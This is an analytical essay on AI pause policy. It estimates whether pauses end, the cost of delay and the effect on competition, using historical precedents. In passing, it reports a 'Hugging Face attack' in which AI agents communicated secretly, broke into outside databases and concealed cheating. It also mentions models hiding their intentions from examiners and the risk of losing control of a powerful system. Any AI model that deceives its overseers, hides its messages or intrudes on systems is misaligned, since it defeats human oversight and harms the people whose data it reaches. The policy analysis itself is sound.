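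Barnett (2023), in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society will restrict advanced AI in a way that delays it by more than ten years and has no fixed end date. The estimate covers such restrictions from any cause, not just a short pause that turns into a long one. Someone deciding whether to support a six-month pause needs to know how much the pause would raise that chance. For example, a pause that raised it from 20% to 25% would be responsible for only five percentage points.

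Barnett describes three routes to an indefinite pause. In the first, governments write one into law because they fear the technology itself, as many did with human cloning and the editing of inheritable genes. Those bans have lasted, but few companies had much to lose from them, whereas AI companies and their customers would have a strong reason to fight a pause. He also cites the 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests, which a treaty made permanent for tests above ground in 1963. But the moratorium had broken down before the treaty, when the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961 and the United States followed, and the treaty still allowed tests underground.

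The second route is repeated extension. Barnett's example is Germany's temporary nuclear moratorium of 2011, which is weaker evidence than it looks because the moratorium returned the country to an older closure plan. One reason he gives to expect the same with AI is that nobody knows how to prove a new system safe, since a model might hide its intentions even from careful examiners. A law that required proof might therefore prolong the pause for decades. He is probably right about strict proof, but a law could require less, as reactor licensing does.

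His other reason is that hardware would pile up during the pause. Ending the pause could then cause a sudden jump in capability, and a government that foresaw this might keep renewing the pause. A government could avoid that choice by raising the limits in steps, though Barnett points out that raising them very slowly would do nearly as much harm as never raising them.

In the third route, regulators tighten the rules until development is legal but impractical, as he thinks they did with American reactors. A participant in the online discussion *How much to update on recent AI governance moves?* doubts that this happens fast enough to matter, because a regulator needs decades, and sometimes a disaster or two, to go from requiring paperwork to making something effectively illegal. The American nuclear record suggests it can happen faster, since the rules for reactors multiplied within the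 1970s, though they were only one reason utilities stopped ordering reactors.

Barnett also lists moratoria that ended quickly: the recombinant DNA pause of 1974, the U.S. pause on gain-of-function research (experiments that can make a virus more dangerous) from 2014, and a partial halt to genetic screening in 2013. His examples show that both outcomes happen, but not how often, because he did not collect them systematically.

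He also argued that a pause of more than a few decades would probably require a global police state. Governments cannot even stop small countries from becoming tax havens, he argued, and a country that broke an AI ban could gain far more than a tax haven does. Enforcement would also get harder over time. The price of computing has halved every two or three years, so a ban that raised it by 1,000% would lose its effect in about a decade. He expected better algorithms to lower the cost of training even faster.

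This calculation assumes that chips keep improving under the ban. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* (2026), by members of a research group that studied the question, describes a pause that would stop production of chips capable of training frontier models. Only one company makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, and training a model well beyond today's best would take hundreds of thousands of chips running for months or years. The group thinks such a pause could last a decade or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient.

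Zach Stein-Perlman replied to Barnett that people and states would almost certainly give up a pause before accepting totalitarian rule, so asking for a pause hardly raises the risk of it. This seems right for democracies, and it means an unpopular pause is more likely to collapse than to lead to a world government. David Manheim objected that Barnett was attacking a proposal few people in the debate had made. Manheim wanted research to continue and regulators to allow each kind of system once experts judged it safe, much as countries banned nuclear tests but kept studying nuclear power. Barnett answered that a moratorium, as the 2023 open letter used the word, means not building the technology until the moratorium ends. Manheim's proposal would restrict dangerous systems forever, which supports Barnett's point that some advocates do not want the restrictions to end.

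### Long restraint under ordinary institutions

Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts agrees that AI development could stop for decades but expects the rest of society to carry on. In *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* (2023), he imagines telling someone in 1978 that, apart from reactors already under way, none would open in the United States until 2023. That person might predict a nuclear war, an economic collapse or a police state. Instead, building reactors became uneconomical, and the economy still grew.

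Heninger wrote partly in answer to the blogger Scott Alexander, who estimated about a 20% chance that AI destroys the world, but over a 50% chance that without AI, people would be dead or sliding into ruin within a century. Heninger thinks the second figure is far too high. He cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of roughly a one-in-thirty chance that engineered or natural diseases cause an existential catastrophe this century.

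Heninger's other examples include research on artificially cooling the planet, which opposition has largely prevented without a ban, and genetically modified babies, which one researcher in China produced before his arrest. He argues that it is easier to prevent a technology from being invented than to stop its spread. New technology tends to come from a few places with unusual concentrations of talent and capital, and when regulation shuts down the work in one of them, it often does not move elsewhere. A country that ignores international rules can copy an existing technology but seldom attracts the people who could invent a new one.

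Nuclear weapons partly fit this pattern. By Heninger's count, only the United States and France developed them independently. According to the Free Beacon, an overwhelming majority of South Koreans now want their country to have its own nuclear weapons. South Korea's restraint has lasted for half a century, but it could still end if the US security guarantee behind it weakens.

Readers of *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* pointed out that the list leaves out bans that failed, such as Prohibition, the bans on illegal drugs and China's attempt to keep silk production to itself. People could make those goods in secret with few resources, which isn't yet true of frontier models. Another reader argued that cheap surveillance drones will soon let states enforce bans they couldn't enforce before, so a ban on AI may be able to last longer than past bans did.

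A third objection was that governments will find AI harder to give up because it pays back its investors much sooner than a reactor, which takes six to eight years to build and longer to break even. One participant answered that policymakers did not expect enormous gains, noting that Britain's main strategy document mentioned AI only 15 times, compared with 43 for nuclear matters. That answer was fair in 2023 but is much weaker now that President Trump openly treats AI as a race with China.

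The most important reply about the harm of delay is that a 50-year ban would outlast most people alive today. Heninger shows that a society can survive such a ban, but it could still miss out on huge benefits. If advanced AI would have prevented even one in a hundred of the world's roughly 62 million deaths a year, a 50-year ban would lead to about 31 million avoidable deaths, and daily life might look normal throughout. Heninger also limits his claim to bans of about 50 to 100 years, because there are few longer historical examples.

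### A recovery that researchers measured

In August 2001, President Bush restricted federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body. Scientists could use federal money only for research on cell lines that already existed. The rule did not apply to private or state funding.

Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, measured how this affected American research. They counted how many papers cited 16 important early papers on these cells each year, separating American-led papers from the rest. Because a fall in the American share could have had other causes, such as the growth of science in Asia, they did the same for 51 early papers on RNA interference, a way of switching genes off. American scientists had pioneered both fields in 1998, and both had spread abroad at similar rates, but the rule affected only stem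 cells. If the American share fell more in stem cells than in RNA interference, the rule was the likely cause.

By this measure, American output was about 51% below the expected level in 2001, 59% below in 2002 and 2003, and an average of 29% below from 2004 to 2007. In 2007 the gap was no longer statistically detectable. Output recovered while the restriction was still in force, since President Obama did not lift it until March 2009.

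Scientists found ways around the federal limits on funding stem cell research. Harvard founded a stem cell institute in 2004 and raised about $50 million from donors by 2006, while keeping the work physically separate from federally funded laboratories. Researchers at the 25 leading universities recovered almost completely, but those elsewhere did not. The number of papers that Americans wrote with foreign partners fell only in 2001. State money did little to start the recovery, since the first state grants came in December 2005.

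The yearly rate of work recovered, but there is no sign that scientists later exceeded the expected level to make up for the shortfalls. If every year counts equally, those shortfalls add up to nearly three years' worth of expected output over seven years. This total may overstate the loss to medicine, because foreign laboratories may have done some of the missing work and some Americans switched to stem cells from adults or animals. The fall in 2001 also came too soon for the August rule to explain much of it, since a paper takes six months to a year to appear. Uncertainty after the 2000 election had probably discouraged research before the rule.

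The stem cell case is therefore a good guide to a restriction that researchers can work around, but less so to a worldwide pause on training AI, which would be designed to block the private money and foreign partners that made this recovery possible.

### Why AI might jump after a pause

During a pause on training, companies could keep installing chips and researchers could keep having ideas. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) models a period in which AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts, which takes 18 months at full speed. The laboratory's computing power doubles every six months whether or not it is training new models, so it quadruples during a year's pause. Quadrupling the computing power used for research doubles the speed of research.

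Under these assumptions, a one-year pause at the start of the period delays its end by only about five months, because the work then takes 11 months instead of 18. If the same pause starts three months before the end, the delay is more than ten months, because little work is left to speed up.

Such catch-up reduces the harm from a delay, but it also reduces the benefit, because safety researchers have less time with each new generation of models. Someone who calls a pause useless because AI would quickly catch up cannot also claim that the pause would set medical progress back by years.

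Growth in computing power could also end a pause early. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) considers two countries that have agreed to stop. As their computing power grows, a country that cheats needs less time to pull ahead, so the other has less time to notice and respond. In the main example, a country that starts six months behind would at first need 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, but fewer than six once the pause has lasted two years. Both countries have reason to keep the agreement for about 19 months. If monitoring costs half as much, this rises to about 32 months, and if it costs twice as much, the agreement fails from the start. Barnett's worry about a pause that never ends may therefore apply less to a treaty between rivals than to a domestic law, though these numbers are only illustrative.

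In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), Heninger looked for similar jumps in other technologies. He searched several hundred graphs of cost, output or performance for cases in which an outside cause, such as a war or a law, halted steady progress and rapid growth then returned the technology to its old trend.

The nearest match was the land speed record. The Second World War stopped progress in 1939, but engineers kept developing jet engines for aircraft. A jet-powered car broke the record in 1963, and speeds rose very quickly for two years but did not quite reach the old trend before progress stopped again. Optical cables returned to their old trend after a halt, but that halt came from a technical problem that took three simultaneous changes to solve. Heninger concluded that AI would more likely resume at its old pace or a slower one.

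Only graphs of technologies that were interrupted can show what happens after an interruption, so his search is weaker evidence than several hundred graphs might suggest. He does not report how many of them included an outside halt that later ended completely. If only a handful did, one partial match is not strong evidence that jumps are rare.

In the discussion of *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, a reader proposed warships as a counterexample. Treaties limited the major navies until 1936, and the American carrier fleet then grew about eightfold during the Second World War, counting each small escort carrier as 30% of a full-sized one. Heninger found a possible jump in the American fleet and perhaps the Italian one, but the data were unreliable. The war is a better explanation for the growth, since the United States would have built many ships to fight Japan with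 or without the treaties.

### What an idle industry loses

AI Impacts gives several reasons why an industry might recover slowly from a ban. Investors put money into new technologies because they expect large future profits, and even a temporary ban makes those profits doubtful. Students choose other careers, and experienced workers leave. Money can return quickly once a ban ends, but rebuilding a skilled workforce takes longer. The technology's inputs may also stop improving. Jet engines kept improving without demand from racing because aircraft makers wanted them, but AI companies are among the largest buyers of advanced chips, so a pause on AI could also slow improvements in chips.

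wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, expects this to happen with AI. The essay argues that recent progress has depended on a rapid rise in investment, and that a pause would probably mean an "AI winter" because the momentum would be hard to restart. Only the slower improvement of chips would then be left.

The inexperienced crews at Vogtle show how severe such losses can be after decades with almost no construction. But AI researchers would lose little of their skill in a pause of a few months, and companies could still sell access to existing models during a pause on training, which would keep engineers employed and chips in demand. wolajacy's prediction is more plausible for a long pause, or for one that investors expect to become long.

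The plan in Mint shows how a pause's design can affect recovery. Factories would switch to making chips that can run approved models but cannot practically train new ones, and the older chips would gradually go out of use. This would prevent a dangerous jump when the pause ended. But developers would also have to wait for new training chips before they could resume, so more of the delay would be permanent.

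### Which pauses ended

The table compares five pauses that people remember because something notable happened. They therefore can't show what share of all pauses end, but they do show which features were present when a pause ended.

| Pause | What it stopped | Planned end | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Certain experiments | A conference the next year | Most work resumed under new rules after seven months |
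| European crop approvals, 1998 | New modified crops | New labeling and tracing rules | Approvals resumed after about six years |
| Embryonic stem cells, 2001 | Federal money for new cell lines | None | A new president lifted it after seven and a half years |
| German reactors, 2011 | Life extensions and eight older reactors | Three months | The eight reactors never restarted |
| Gain-of-function research, 2014 | Federal money for some virus experiments | A new review policy | Funding resumed after three years |

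Setting an end date did not guarantee that the paused activity would resume. Germany's three-month moratorium had the clearest end date of the five pauses, but the government used the time to decide to close the reactors. The recombinant DNA, crop and gain-of-function pauses ended after officials or scientists finished a specific task, such as writing guidelines. A task gives people a reason to reconsider the pause and a way to tell when they are done, though it can take years, as it did in the European crop case.

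Narrow pauses seem to have been easier to end and recover from. AI Impacts argues that temporary bans tend to continue because the coalition that won the ban still exists when the ban comes up for renewal, while the banned industry has become poorer. This applies less when a rule stops only part of the work. In 1974, most biologists kept their laboratories and funding, and they wanted to resume the paused experiments. The scientists who called that pause also ran the conference that ended it, whereas many of the German politicians in charge of the nuclear moratorium wanted nuclear power to end.

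None of the five pauses depended on a regular renewal vote. The nearest example is the Dickey-Wicker Amendment, which bars federal funding for research that creates or destroys human embryos. It is part of an annual spending bill, so it lapses unless Congress passes it again, and Congress has renewed it for more than 25 years. A renewal vote makes it easier to end a rule that has lost its support, but does little to end one that remains popular or that nobody wants to be blamed for ending.

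Pauses also tend to leave rules in place after they end. AI Impacts notes that recombinant DNA research is still more tightly regulated than it was before 1974, although it wrongly describes the original pause as covering all such experiments. Some of these rules may do more good than harm, but an estimate that covers only the pause itself omits them.

The AI proposals differ in how the delay would end. The pause that Susan Rice favors would end when a condition is met rather than on a set date. The pause could last indefinitely, as Barnett fears, if nobody can agree on how to test whether leading AI could escape human control. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would end automatically for each model, but the law requiring it would stay in force, and Congress could later lengthen the wait.

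## Carrying a past cost over to AI, and when the result is wrong

Suppose that governments delay frontier AI by two years, and someone estimates the cost from an earlier technology. The cost is [1 − (1 − f)e^(−rD)]V, minus any harm that the delay prevented, where V is the value of the benefits without a delay, r is the discount rate, D is the length of the delay, and f is the share of the benefits lost for good. With r at 3% and D at two years, the result depends on the f taken from the past case.

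| What happened in the source case | f | Harm avoided | Net cost of a two-year AI delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the benefits never arrived | 0.5 | none | 53% of V |
| All the benefits arrived, but late | 0 | none | 6% of V |
| All the benefits arrived late, and the delay prevented some harm | 0 | 10% of V | a gain of 4% of V |

The figures for f and avoided harm are illustrative, because nobody has measured either for a whole technology. People cite the reactors America never built as an example of benefits that never arrived, the recombinant DNA pause as an example of benefits that came a little late, and thalidomide as an example of avoided harm.

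Lateness explains very little of the gap between 53% and 6%. If every benefit eventually arrived, it would take a 25-year delay to produce a loss of 53% of V. The dispute is therefore about f and avoided harm, and comparing AI with nuclear power overall does little to settle it. American reactors faced rising construction costs, weakening demand, competition from other plants that could supply the same electricity, and the dispersal of experienced crews. A two-year delay to AI would have a similar f only if something comparable happened, such as investors and engineers leaving for good.

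The nuclear case can even support a delay, because accidents abroad turned Italians and Germans against their own reactors. Suppose AI developed on schedule has a 10% chance of an accident that makes the public reject half its benefits. The expected loss is 5% of V, so a two-year delay that removed this chance would save almost as much as it lost. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, describes a similar case with self-driving cars. Cruise put its cars on the road more aggressively than Waymo, lost its licence and fell behind.

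### Chips that governments can count and software they cannot

Vermeer compares four technologies on features that affect which kind of regulation works. The last column below describes frontier AI in 2026 using the same features. The genetic engineering entries describe the field at the time of the Asilomar conference.

| Feature | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering | Frontier AI |
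|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Civilian and military uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| High barriers to entry | Yes | Falling over time | No | No | High for training, low for copying |
| Physical assets that governments can control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Chips, but not finished models |

Training a frontier model matches nuclear technology in every row, while a finished model matches encryption software. The best precedent therefore depends on what a rule restricts. Nuclear history is more relevant to a pause on training, and encryption history to a ban on sharing finished models.

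The U.S. export controls on encryption went badly. In the 1970s, academics invented public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key. The National Security Agency feared that foreigners it wanted to spy on would use it. For about two decades, the government classified encryption products as munitions and restricted exports of the strong ones. Vermeer thinks this probably limited the spread of strong encryption, but the users who worried the agency most could still get it. American software companies lost sales to foreign competitors. Developers also wrote deliberately weak encryption into technical standards so that products could be exported. Researchers were still finding security holes linked to this practice in 2023, more than 20 years after the government lifted most of the controls.

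In this case, the controls held back law-abiding companies more than determined adversaries, and some of the damage outlasted the rules. Restrictions on finished models could have the same effects, which should concern anyone who favors them.

AI capabilities also become cheaper very quickly. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, says that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip a couple of years later. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), a follow-up to *AI as Normal Technology*, argues that AI has no bottleneck equivalent to the enriched uranium that nuclear weapons require. It also argues that adversaries can match the best models within months, so restrictions on the spread of AI would probably delay them by a few months at most. If so, anyone who assumes that such restrictions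 would last as long as the Nonproliferation Treaty will overestimate both the benefits lost and the harm prevented.

These arguments are weaker against a pause on training, because nobody can copy a model that nobody has trained. They do show that once someone trains it, there is little time left to prepare. Toner calls this interval an adaptation buffer and wants to use it for defensive measures. She argues that doing nothing is also a mistake, because dangerous AI is still dangerous even if its spread is hard to stop.

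### The view that AI is a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to follow the pattern of earlier technologies unless specific evidence shows otherwise. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies too, so the word doesn't mean unimportant. They argue mainly that a new capability does little for the economy until companies build products with it and other organisations change how they work. Electric power took nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station to show up in productivity statistics, because factory owners gained little until they had redesigned their buildings and reorganised their workers. In a 2026 interview with Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan forecasts that AI's effects will also take decades.

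Slow adoption alone does not show that a two-year delay would hardly matter. If every company takes ten years to adopt each new model, a model that arrives two years late delivers its benefits two years late. The delay still costs about 6% of V, although V itself is smaller because slow adoption puts the benefits further in the future.

A delay does little harm when users have not yet adopted much of what existing models can do. They can keep improving during a pause and lose nothing until this backlog runs out. The National's *An AI slowdown could be exactly what businesses need* (2026) offers evidence of such a backlog. In the Stanford AI Index, 88% of surveyed organisations used AI somewhere in their business in 2025, but their use of AI agents was below 10% in almost every business function. Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis put generative AI's share of working hours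 at 5.7% in August 2025. The newspaper also cites a trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI, but the programmers used tools from early 2025, which are now badly out of date.

Some users, such as mathematicians and AI researchers, have almost no backlog and can use a better model almost as soon as it appears. Mint's *Data-centre slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI has released 722 manuscripts with solutions to 377 open questions in mathematics, while the article's writer still can't get a bank's chatbot to sort out a transfer of funds. If users with almost no backlog account for a fifth of V and everyone else has a backlog of more than two years, a two-year delay costs about 1.2% of V instead of 6%.

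That estimate is too low if better models would help the slow adopters catch up. A company may need years to connect today's models to its data and redesign its work around them, but a more capable agent might do much of that itself. Delaying that agent would then also delay the companies with the most of this work left to do. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that there are strict limits on how fast AI can progress.

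Harm can arrive faster than benefits. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* concedes that an attacker can use AI against an organisation that has not yet adopted it. A bank may take five years to install a model that a thief can use against it on the day of release. If some harms come at once while most benefits come slowly, a short delay at the frontier could prevent more harm than the small delay to benefits would suggest. The essay accepts a mild version of this argument, that well-run tests before release could give defenders more time to prepare.

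*AI as Normal Technology* still opposes strict limits on who may have powerful AI, arguing that defenders need the strongest models too, for instance to find and fix weaknesses in their own software. It adds that nobody can reliably quantify the benefits such limits would forgo. Expressing the cost as a percentage of V avoids part of this problem, because one can compare a two-year delay with a four-year delay without knowing V. But weighing forgone benefits against deaths from an AI-assisted attack requires a value for V in lives or money, so the objection still applies to that comparison.

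Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, proposes five tests of whether AI is still following earlier patterns:

- Simple trends continue to predict how well models perform.
- Systems do not substantially improve themselves without human oversight.
- Audits and incident reports reliably reduce harm.
- Computing power, energy and data still limit progress.
- Labour markets, schools and laws adapt within years, before change overwhelms them.

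The evidence on self-improvement is mixed. Amodei says that AI systems now do much of the work of building their successors. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) reports that AI agents could not yet carry out open-ended AI research, since expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. Both can be true, because an agent may write most of a project's code without being able to choose a good project. Resources still limit training, which requires enormous data centers. Past patterns therefore remain a reasonable starting point for estimating how fast businesses will benefit from AI, but a less reliable guide to how fast AI itself will improve.

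### A technology with many uses

Researchers who estimated the harm from missing reactors could count them and compare their electricity with coal's, because a kilowatt-hour is the same to the customer whichever plant produced it. AI has no such unit, and the substitute differs from one user to the next. A programmer who can't have the newest model uses the previous one, which may be nearly as good, but a patient whose disease only a future model could help cure has no substitute.

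It would also be hard to say when a delayed capability had arrived. The atomic bomb's builders knew they had succeeded when it exploded, but *AGI is not a milestone* argues that no comparable event would mark the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Companies could train a model that meets some definition of AGI without any immediate effect on the economy. An estimate such as "AGI arrives two years late" therefore doesn't specify which benefits would be late.

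Single-product cases tend to understate the cost of delaying AI, because a general-purpose technology also improves other industries. A better model may help one company design batteries and another schedule hospital staff. If half of AI's benefits come through such improvements, an estimate that includes only what AI's direct customers gain will miss half the loss. Nuclear weapons are an even poorer guide, because countries that gave them up lost few civilian benefits. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* points out that AI is not itself a weapon and that its most common uses will probably be commercial or non-weapons military uses. Limiting access to AI to prevent attacks would also withhold it from hospitals and factories.

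A reactor that nobody builds produces no power, but a pause on training new AI models leaves the existing ones in use. The loss from such a pause is the difference in value between the models people would have had and the ones they already have. Multiplying the total value of AI by the share of nuclear power that never arrived would therefore count benefits people are already getting as losses.

AI also speeds up research, including research on its own safety. None of the technologies in the main source cases does so to nearly the same degree. India's wait for Golden Rice, for example, did not deprive scientists of a tool for testing rice.

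In medicine, the harm from delaying AI depends on what limits the supply of new treatments. A common objection to AI companies' promises, as Kapoor and colleagues describe it, is that AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials will still take years. Long trials do not by themselves make a delay harmless. If every promising drug enters trials as soon as it is found, a drug that AI finds two years late reaches patients two years late, however long the trials take. The delay does no harm only if drugs are already waiting for trials and the queue would last through the pause. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that researchers look for ways to make drug testing faster. If researchers could safely shorten testing by two years, patients would get a new drug on the original date even after a two-year pause in AI.

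The same feature makes a delay less useful for safety research. Suppose researchers using today's models remove 10% of the remaining risk each year, and next year's models would let them remove 30%. After two years, 81% of the original risk remains if they have only today's models, and 63% if they use the better models in the second year. On these invented figures, a pause on all new models leaves more risk than continuing, provided the better models are no more dangerous.

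That condition is doubtful, since the fear is that better models will be more dangerous. Safety researchers may also have a backlog, since Amodei thinks they still have a great deal to learn from current models. If he is right, they could work usefully for a year or two before needing a stronger model. A ten-year pause would be harder to defend on this ground, because they would eventually learn what they could from the existing models.

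### Two years at AI's speed

A reactor that opens two years late is much the same as planned, but frontier AI changes far more in that time. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that it took models only four years to go from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

The faster a technology's benefits grow, the more users lose by being behind. If yearly benefits grow by 3% a year, users who are two years behind lose about 6% of the benefits in any given year. If they grow by 50% a year, those users lose about 56%. Someone who carries over a yearly loss from a slow-moving technology will therefore understate what AI users lose while growth is this fast. The loss shrinks as growth slows, and disappears once benefits level off. These figures depend on growth in benefits, which may be much slower than growth in the models' abilities if most businesses have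 a backlog.

The speed of AI development also changes what people can do with a delay. The biologists who paused their experiments in 1974 reached an agreement at Asilomar about seven months later. Röhrlich recalls in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that creating the International Atomic Energy Agency took more than a decade after the Second World War. Two years is long enough for an AI company to develop several generations of models, but it is very little time for governments to negotiate a treaty. A pause as short as the one before Asilomar would therefore probably not give governments enough time.

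Röhrlich, a historian of the agency, also disputes that nuclear technology was easy to regulate because its peaceful and dangerous uses were clearly separate. Most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons were about where to draw the line between the two, and governments settled it through long technical and political negotiations. They adopted the controls they could agree on, which were not always the most reliable. An AI agreement might take as much negotiation, and the models would keep changing in the meantime unless developers had paused.

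### Rivals who keep going

A country that closes its reactors reduces its own risk of an accident even if other countries keep running theirs. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the local effects of accidents help explain why nuclear power, unlike nuclear weapons, never led to an arms race. They think most AI accidents will be local too. But if developers lost control of a very powerful system, the damage could spread worldwide, including to a country that had paused alone.

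Suppose the leading country pauses for two years while a rival six months behind continues. The world then gets the new capability only six months late and loses 1.5% of V instead of 6%. An estimate based on a source case in which everyone stopped will overstate the world's loss but understate the loss to the country that pauses, since that country also gives up its lead.

The danger may rise as well. If the leader's system would carry a 10% risk of catastrophe and the rival's a 15% risk, letting the rival go first lowers the expected value from 90% of V to about 84%. Most of that loss comes from the extra risk, and very little from the six-month wait. If the rival were more careful than the leader, the same arithmetic would favor letting it go first. Estimates based on Golden Rice or a vaccine leave out this difference in risk, because a medicine that works helps a patient whichever country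 developed it.

How much a lost lead matters is uncertain. Mint's *Data-centre slowdown* argues that even a company with a fully self-improving model might lead by only a month or two. It adds that Chinese models have stayed only a few months behind the best American ones. If leads are that short, a country that loses one can probably catch up, so it loses little. But a country that paused alone would then have only a few months for safety work before a rival caught up.

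Amodei's answer is to lengthen the lead before giving any of it up. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he supports limits on the advanced chips and chipmaking equipment that China can buy, stronger protection against model theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. In remarks quoted by NPR, he says a worldwide agreement would need either fully verifiable compliance or limits mild enough that a country would survive militarily if another one cheated.

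Vermeer's history of genetic engineering shows why such agreements are difficult. The 1974 pause held because a fairly small community of researchers agreed on the risks, which were mostly technical. When scientists later called for a moratorium on editing inheritable human genes, the dispute was also about ethics, more money was at stake, and leading researchers disagreed about whether a moratorium would help. Vermeer concluded in 2024 that a moratorium on AI would probably fail without a consensus on the risks, but that a serious incident might create one. Since then, the attack on Hugging Face has helped persuade Amodei to back a slowdown, and other laboratory heads have also backed one. The American and Chinese governments have not, so the resemblance to 1974 is still weak.

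### Rules that protect the leaders

In 1974 there was hardly any industry based on gene splicing, so the biologists' pause didn't protect any company's market share. A pause on AI would begin when a few companies already had the best models, the most chips and the most customers. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, told NPR that smaller rivals locked out of a market must either sell themselves to the leader or go out of business.

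Even a rule that treats every company alike can have this effect. If compliance costs $50 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.5% of its revenue on it, while one with $100 million spends half. If companies fail as a result, customers may pay more for worse products because they have fewer alternatives. The higher prices are partly a transfer from customers to the surviving companies, but the products that the failed companies would have made are a real loss. If no other products would have matched them, the loss raises f.

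Narayanan and Kapoor also see a loss of safety. When many applications depend on one model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can exploit all of them, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Safety research also suffers, because only researchers at the few companies that build the best models have full access to them.

How a delay affects competition depends heavily on the design of the rule. A freeze on the whole industry keeps a company that is six months behind the leaders six months behind, while a limit that applies only to models beyond today's frontier lets it catch up as the leaders wait. A single 90-day wait that bound only the leaders would cut its gap from six months to three. Critics who warn that slowing AI would entrench today's companies are therefore right about an industry-wide freeze, which makes the market less competitive, but a limit on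 the leaders could make it more competitive.

Who writes the rule also matters. In *Slippery slop* (2026), Khan objects to letting AI companies regulate themselves or coordinate a slowdown under an antitrust exemption. She cites Meta, which began setting up its own oversight in about 2018 while, according to evidence in later trials, concealing proof that its products harmed children. She proposes mandatory testing, independent supervision and breaking up the largest AI companies, and notes that the United States has successfully regulated powerful technologies from railroads to nuclear energy. Many critics of nuclear regulation would dispute the nuclear example. Still, her proposals show that it is possible to restrain AI without leaving the leading companies in charge.

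### A catastrophe that no record can contain

Humanity survived every past technology that people study, so the historical record can't include one that killed everyone. The record can show how many people died of air pollution or waited too long for a medicine, but an estimate of avoided harm based on it will leave out the outcome that the strongest supporters of a slowdown fear most.

A record without human extinction is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If humanity had developed 20 dangerous technologies, each with a 5% chance of causing extinction, it would still have had a 36% chance of surviving them all. And anyone alive to consult the record will find no extinction in it, however large the risks were.

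Makrehchi observes that history has no example of a true singularity, a break after which familiar institutions stop working. His list runs from the invention of writing to the internet and includes the Black Death and nuclear weapons. He finds that societies eventually absorbed the change in each case. He does not treat this as proof that AI is safe, and he recommends planning for extreme risks too. That caution is justified, because survivors would compile the same list whether such risks were negligible or large.

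The obvious reply is that nobody should restrict a technology because of a danger for which there is no evidence. Röhrlich notes that Hiroshima and Nagasaki showed people what nuclear weapons do, while there has been no such demonstration for AI. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced system acts against its developers' intentions with disastrous results, a speculative risk. They mean that the true risk may be zero and that further research could show whether it is. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 until more measurements settled the question.

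This comparison helps both sides. A probability can reflect ignorance that later evidence will remove, but the prospect of that evidence also makes it valuable to keep an option open. Nobody would have wanted to take irreversible action against the asteroid just before the measurements came in. A delay to AI is worth more if tests during the delay are likely to show whether the danger is real, and less if only building the next system could reveal it.

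*p(Doom) Is Stupid* (Breakthrough Journal, 2026), by two writers who have long argued against predictions of environmental catastrophe, makes a more practical objection. They find that new risks usually resemble old ones more than people admit, and that useful remedies are less sweeping than either alarmists or their critics suppose. A pattern that usually holds is not much help with a danger that would have to happen only once. Their advice to examine the exact path to a catastrophe is better, because it does not depend on counting past disasters. In the Hugging Face attack, for example, the agents communicated secretly, broke into outside databases and concealed cheating. Investigators can work out which safeguards would have stopped each of these steps.

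Even a good estimate of how often past technologies went wrong would not give a fixed risk for AI. Amodei argues in his November essay that the risk depends heavily on how people build and govern the technology, and he rejects the comparison to rolling dice with a set probability of disaster. Evidence from nuclear reactors supports his argument, since engineers expect far fewer core accidents in the newest designs than in the generation that includes Chernobyl.

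Past delays can help estimate what people lose by waiting. Whether two years of work would lower the risk enough to make up for that loss depends on what researchers can learn from AI systems themselves.

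## Using several past cases together, and how well that forecasts

An estimate of the cost of an AI delay based on a single past case also reflects whatever was peculiar to that case. Comparing several cases should help, and researchers have developed procedures for doing so. Some of these procedures have been tested for accuracy, but on subjects such as road budgets rather than delayed technologies.

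### Checking an analogy before using it

Richard Neustadt and Ernest May taught a procedure at Harvard for assessing a past case that somebody has compared to a present decision. Harvard Business Review's *Harvard Business Essentials, Decision Making* (2005) sets it out as five questions. Officials ask what they know about the present situation, what is unclear, what they presume, how the past case resembles the present one, and how it differs. They then judge how much weight the case deserves and list what they still need to find out.

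The table applies the procedure to the claim that a two-year AI pause would become permanent, as Germany's three-month nuclear moratorium did in 2011.

| List | Entries |
|---|---|
| Known | Heads of several leading laboratories support a slowdown, while the American and Chinese governments have objected |
| Unclear | What evidence of safety would be enough to end the pause |
| Presumed | Researchers would use the time to make AI safer |
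| Likenesses | An alarming incident came first, and some supporters want restrictions that never end |
| Differences | Germany had an older plan to close its reactors, and no rival gained a military lead when it did |

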